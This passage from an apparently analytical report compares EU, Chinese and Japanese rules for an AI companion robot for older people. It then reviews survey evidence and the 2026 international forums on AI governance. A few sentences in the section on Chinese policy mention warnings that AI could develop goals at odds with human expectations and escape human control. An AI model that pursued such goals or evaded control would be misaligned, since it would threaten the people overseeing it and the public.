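| Japan | General consumer and privacy law, with no disclosure duty in the AI Promotion Act | Product safety law and strict product liability also apply |

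In the EU, the company should tell users of both versions that they are interacting with an AI. The robot's wheels and joints make this more obvious, but the company cannot safely rely on that when selling to older people. Both versions would probably also need to remind users periodically, because they are companions and their users are older.

Which law governs the robot's physical safety is less clear. The robot has a motor and moving parts, so it fits the Machinery Regulation's definition of machinery. But the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if electrical or radio equipment law covers them. The company could argue that its robot is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. If it succeeded, the robot would still have to be electrically safe, but the Machinery Regulation's requirements on gestures, planned actions and psychological stress would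 not apply. A version built for care homes might not qualify for the exclusion, even if it had the same body and software.

In China, the interim measures would apply to both versions, because both offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures encourage companionship for older people, but the company would have to assess the service's safety before launch, collect an emergency contact, and prominently warn older users about safety risks. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their assessments, but a robot with preinstalled software might avoid this check. The two-hour reminder is also easier to apply to an app. If a robot follows its owner around all day and occasionally speaks, it is unclear when two hours of continuous use have passed.

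The company might also want the companion to imitate the user's daughter. According to Geopolitechs and Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, the draft measures would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives. The final measures ban virtual relatives only for minors. An older user may therefore have a virtual daughter, provided the company does not encourage dependence. This gives the user more choice, but it leaves the company, which earns more if the user keeps talking, to judge when affection has become dependence.

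Age is also a crude sign of vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose considering mental condition too. A sociable 80-year-old may need less protection from an AI companion than a severely depressed 40-year-old. The same objection applies to using nationality as a guide.

In Japan, the two versions differ most in the legal claims available after an injury. Japan's Product Liability Act makes manufacturers liable for defects in movable goods without proof of negligence. If a defect makes the robot trip its owner, she can bring a claim under that law. If the app gives her dangerous advice about her pills, she would probably have to rely on a contract or prove negligence, because software on its own is not a movable good.

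To simplify matters, the company could tell and remind users in all three markets that the companion is an AI, and offer an emergency contact, while adapting its voice and manner to each customer. But it could not apply the strictest rule everywhere. Telling a daughter about her mother's suicidal thoughts may be compulsory in China, while in the EU the company would need a legal basis for sharing this sensitive health information. It would have to agree with each European customer, before any crisis, on whom the companion may call and when.

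## What the differences imply for international agreement on AI

The company with the companion for older people would find it simpler if the EU, China and Japan had the same rules. Governments discussed AI at a series of summits in 2025 and 2026, but their publics may feel too differently about AI for them to agree on much. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People in some countries accept AI much more readily than people in others.
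2. People who accept AI more readily want fewer rules for it.
3. Governments adopt the rules their people want.
4. Governments that want different rules at home can't agree on common ones.

Surveys leave little doubt that acceptance differs between countries, at least for AI in general. The other steps are much weaker.

### How much demand for regulation varies

In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries whether AI needs regulation, and 70% said it does. India was the only country where fewer than half agreed (48%). Elsewhere the share ranged from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland. It was about 70% in Japan and the United States, and about 65% in South Korea and China.

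Support for AI regulation differs less between emerging and advanced economies than trust in AI does. Melbourne Business School reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. Based on the country figures, demand for regulation appears to be only about 6 points higher in advanced economies.

Trust and demand for regulation seem to be related. Finland has the lowest trust of the 47 countries and the highest demand for regulation, while India has the second-highest trust and the lowest demand. But Spain has above-average trust, and about 80% of respondents there want regulation. In the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed twice, willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024, while the share who wanted regulation stayed at 71%.

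Public opinion varies much more between countries on whether existing rules are adequate than on whether AI needs regulation. Across all 47 countries, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points on the first question and 7 on the second. In China, 69% of people said that existing laws and safeguards were adequate, compared with 29% in the United States and 23% in Japan. Some of this variation may reflect different laws. Japan, for example, had not yet passed its AI Promotion Act when the survey took place. However, about 83% of people were not aware of any rules on AI in their country, and even in China, where awareness was highest, only 49% knew of any.

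Two people who agree that AI "needs regulation" may want opposite policies, such as a ban on AI companions and a subsidy for them. The survey's excess of young and university-educated people in emerging economies may distort its results on regulation less than its results on trust. A later experiment found that better-educated people and older people both tend to want more regulation, so the two biases partly offset each other.

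### What kind of rules people choose

For that experiment, described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

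Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points, so participants chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The average preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large and varied by country.

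| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference (p = .072) | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
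| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

Support for international rules does not follow trust in AI. Indians trust AI far more than Germans do, yet both prefer international rules. The Chinese also trust AI far more than Americans do, and neither public prefers them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers may be thinking about their country's competitive position, as people often do with trade. If so, rivalry between the two countries is a bigger obstacle to agreement than cultural differences are.

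The Chinese preference for national rules is compatible with support for international ones. In every country surveyed by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, between 60% and 86% of people supported international laws on AI. Survey participants could support several kinds of regulation, while participants in the experiment had to choose between them.

Wording can also change how much regulation people seem to want. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of people preferred advancing science through AI innovation to protecting affected industries through regulation. The question was about protecting industries, so the result need not contradict the preference for safety. Someone could choose innovation over protecting taxi companies and still want strict safety tests for driverless cars.

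### Whether governments follow public opinion

The American public is wary of AI, but its government's policy is permissive. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute is an advocacy group, but its result fits the experiment, in which the least popular combination was innovation-focused national rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg consider that combination close to current American policy.

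One reason for the mismatch may be that Americans doubt their government would regulate well. Only 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and below the average of 54%, according to Stanford HAI. Voters who want rules but expect bad ones may not punish a politician for not regulating AI.

Policymakers' preferences may also differ from those of most voters. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Ministers and senior officials mostly come from that group, so they could misjudge what the public wants even if they meant to follow it.

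China's government, by contrast, issues strong warnings to a public that trusts AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months earlier, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks.

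The Chinese government also promotes AI energetically. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, combines praise for a powerful new Chinese model with Xi Jinping's call to guide AI by "international consensus". The title of an opinion piece in China Daily, another state newspaper, sums up this position: *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down either, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

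Public opinion could explain why China's leaders promote AI, but it can hardly explain why they warn about it, since most Chinese people think existing safeguards are adequate. The leaders may be listening to scientists, or they may worry about losing control of a technology that could also threaten the party. They also differ from the public on where rules should come from, since Chinese participants preferred national regulation and the government is founding an international AI organisation. However, that organisation is meant for cooperation in general and may never write binding rules.

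Agreement between a government and its people can also be misleading, because governments influence opinion. If a state praises AI for years and its citizens come to trust AI, policy will match public opinion in surveys even though the government did not base its policy on that opinion.

American diplomacy also changed faster than American opinion. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, though China signed it. A year later, the United States endorsed a similar declaration in New Delhi. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose by only about two percentage points.

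These cases show that governments can depart from public opinion on AI, but not that they can always do so. Public opinion could matter more for a binding treaty than it has for the declarations so far, because legislators who face elections usually have to approve a treaty, while a president can endorse a voluntary declaration without legislative approval.

### Agreement without shared values

Governments that want different domestic rules may still be able to agree on some common ones. Suppose country A wants every companion robot to have an emergency stop and a two-hour reminder, and country B wants only the emergency stop. They can agree to require the emergency stop as a minimum, and A can add the reminder. Their difference becomes an obstacle only if the agreement forbids stricter national rules, as the EU's Machinery Regulation does to make trade easier.

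Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues make a broader case for optimism in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which focuses on East Asia, Europe and North America. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, rather than fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between these regions. Where values do differ, countries don't need common standards in every area of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practice for different reasons. For example, a government that values individual rights and one that values social stability could both require companies to report serious accidents.

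Later evidence supports part of this view. Melbourne Business School reports that people in all 47 countries have similar concerns about AI's risks and trust its technical ability more than its safety. In the experiment, the combination of safety, government authority and international rules was fairly popular in China, Europe and the United States, although Chinese participants liked government-led national rules even more.

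The clearest recent case of practical agreement is between the American and Chinese leaders. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Donald Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little.

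The missing detail matters because people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. A human could be "involved" by approving every target, or by choosing an area in the morning and letting drones pick targets there all day. An agreement on practice has to specify what the human must do, and disagreements about values may return at that stage.

#### Whether universal principles are Western ones

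Critics object that principles presented as universal often contain Western assumptions. Ge and colleagues found that European Americans cared more than Chinese participants about having control over an AI system, and less about feeling connected to it. This suggests that a declaration centred on individual control that leaves out connection would suit European Americans better, even if nobody in the Chinese group objected to it.

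A related complaint is about who writes the rules. According to IT-Online, countries with advanced AI sectors have done most to shape the existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say. This complaint divides countries by power and wealth rather than culture. It applies to China as well as the United States, and "international consensus" could hide Chinese assumptions just as "universal principles" could hide Western ones.

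Some survey results do not fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked whether safeguards such as human override, clear accountability and compliance with international standards would make people more willing to trust AI. Overall agreement ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Turkey and Nigeria. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most people in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy, which are EU members. But in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, a third or fewer trusted it to do so.

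Critics reasonably reply that the Melbourne researchers chose the list of safeguards, so people could approve or reject what was on it but couldn't say what was missing. Someone in Nairobi might want human override but care much more that AI speaks her language or that her country owns some of the computers. To find out what matters most to people, researchers would have to ask open questions in each country first and build the list from the answers.

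Governments' stated priorities give this reply some support. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and develop AI, while most other groups put safety first. For many governments, unequal access to AI may be a greater obstacle to agreement than differing attitudes to it.

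### What the international forums agreed

The main agreements of 2026 are broad, and most are voluntary.

| Forum | Who took part or signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US and China | Voluntary declaration with seven themes |
| G7 summit, Évian, June | The G7 | Nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online |
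| Pax Silica summit, Washington, June | 24 signatories to date; 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI | Cooperation on supply chains and a pro-growth approach to AI |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | 163 national delegations | Summary of four areas of convergence |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | 29 countries | Agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| APEC summit, Shenzhen, November | Leaders of Asia-Pacific economies | Statement on technology, employment and prosperity |

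Fortune (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. The meeting's declaration covers subjects such as access to AI resources, trusted systems, science and skills (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). It later had more than 90 endorsers (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*).

The UN meeting had the widest participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The meeting's two chairs saw convergence on AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights, child protection and the need for cooperation, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A scientific panel presented its first report there but made no policy recommendations, because the panel's chairs thought that would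 politicise the evidence. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

Governments came closest to specific measures on the subject of children. The G7 leaders committed to age-appropriate AI systems, such as chatbots that adapt their language for a child, and to coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People with very different views of AI can presumably agree on these measures.

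The rival groupings don't follow public attitudes to AI. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, gained ten members in June 2026. They include Germany, where average trust in AI is 3.5 out of 7, and Costa Rica, where it is 4.4. Trade and security explain its membership better than public acceptance of AI does.

Differences in acceptance could still make agreement harder. A government gives up little by endorsing voluntary principles, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that the same governments would accept binding limits. A treaty that required, say, the same restrictions on AI companions in China and the United States would be a harder test.

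#### Robots in international agreements

Robots are not a separate subject in either the New Delhi declaration's seven themes or the UN chairs' four areas of convergence. The EU's statement to the UN meeting, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, mentions robots, but as a source of economic growth alongside industrial AI. The World AI Conference had robots on display, but the organisation that countries agreed to found there is for AI as a whole.

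Weapons are the main exception. At the UN meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. These are often embodied agents, such as drones, but they are singled out because they can kill without a human decision. Software that chooses targets for a human pilot has no body of its own but raises much the same problem.

Across the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, support for international rules was strongest for military AI. But even on military AI, Chinese participants strongly preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The two publics whose governments matter most to a military AI agreement are therefore among the least supportive of one, which makes their leaders' statement on military decisions more surprising.

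The lack of a separate agreement may matter little for civilian robots. Manufacturers in many countries already use the same ISO safety standards, regardless of local attitudes toward robots. In the most direct comparison of China and the United States, giving an AI a body increased trust by about the same small amount in both countries, so public attitudes give those two governments no obvious reason to negotiate about robots separately.

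Chatbots may need international rules more urgently than robots do. A country that distrusts a foreign companion robot can stop the shipment at the port and test one of the robots. It has far less control over an app that its citizens can reach from their phones. Port tests are also less useful for a robot that runs on a foreign company's servers, because its behaviour can change after it passes.
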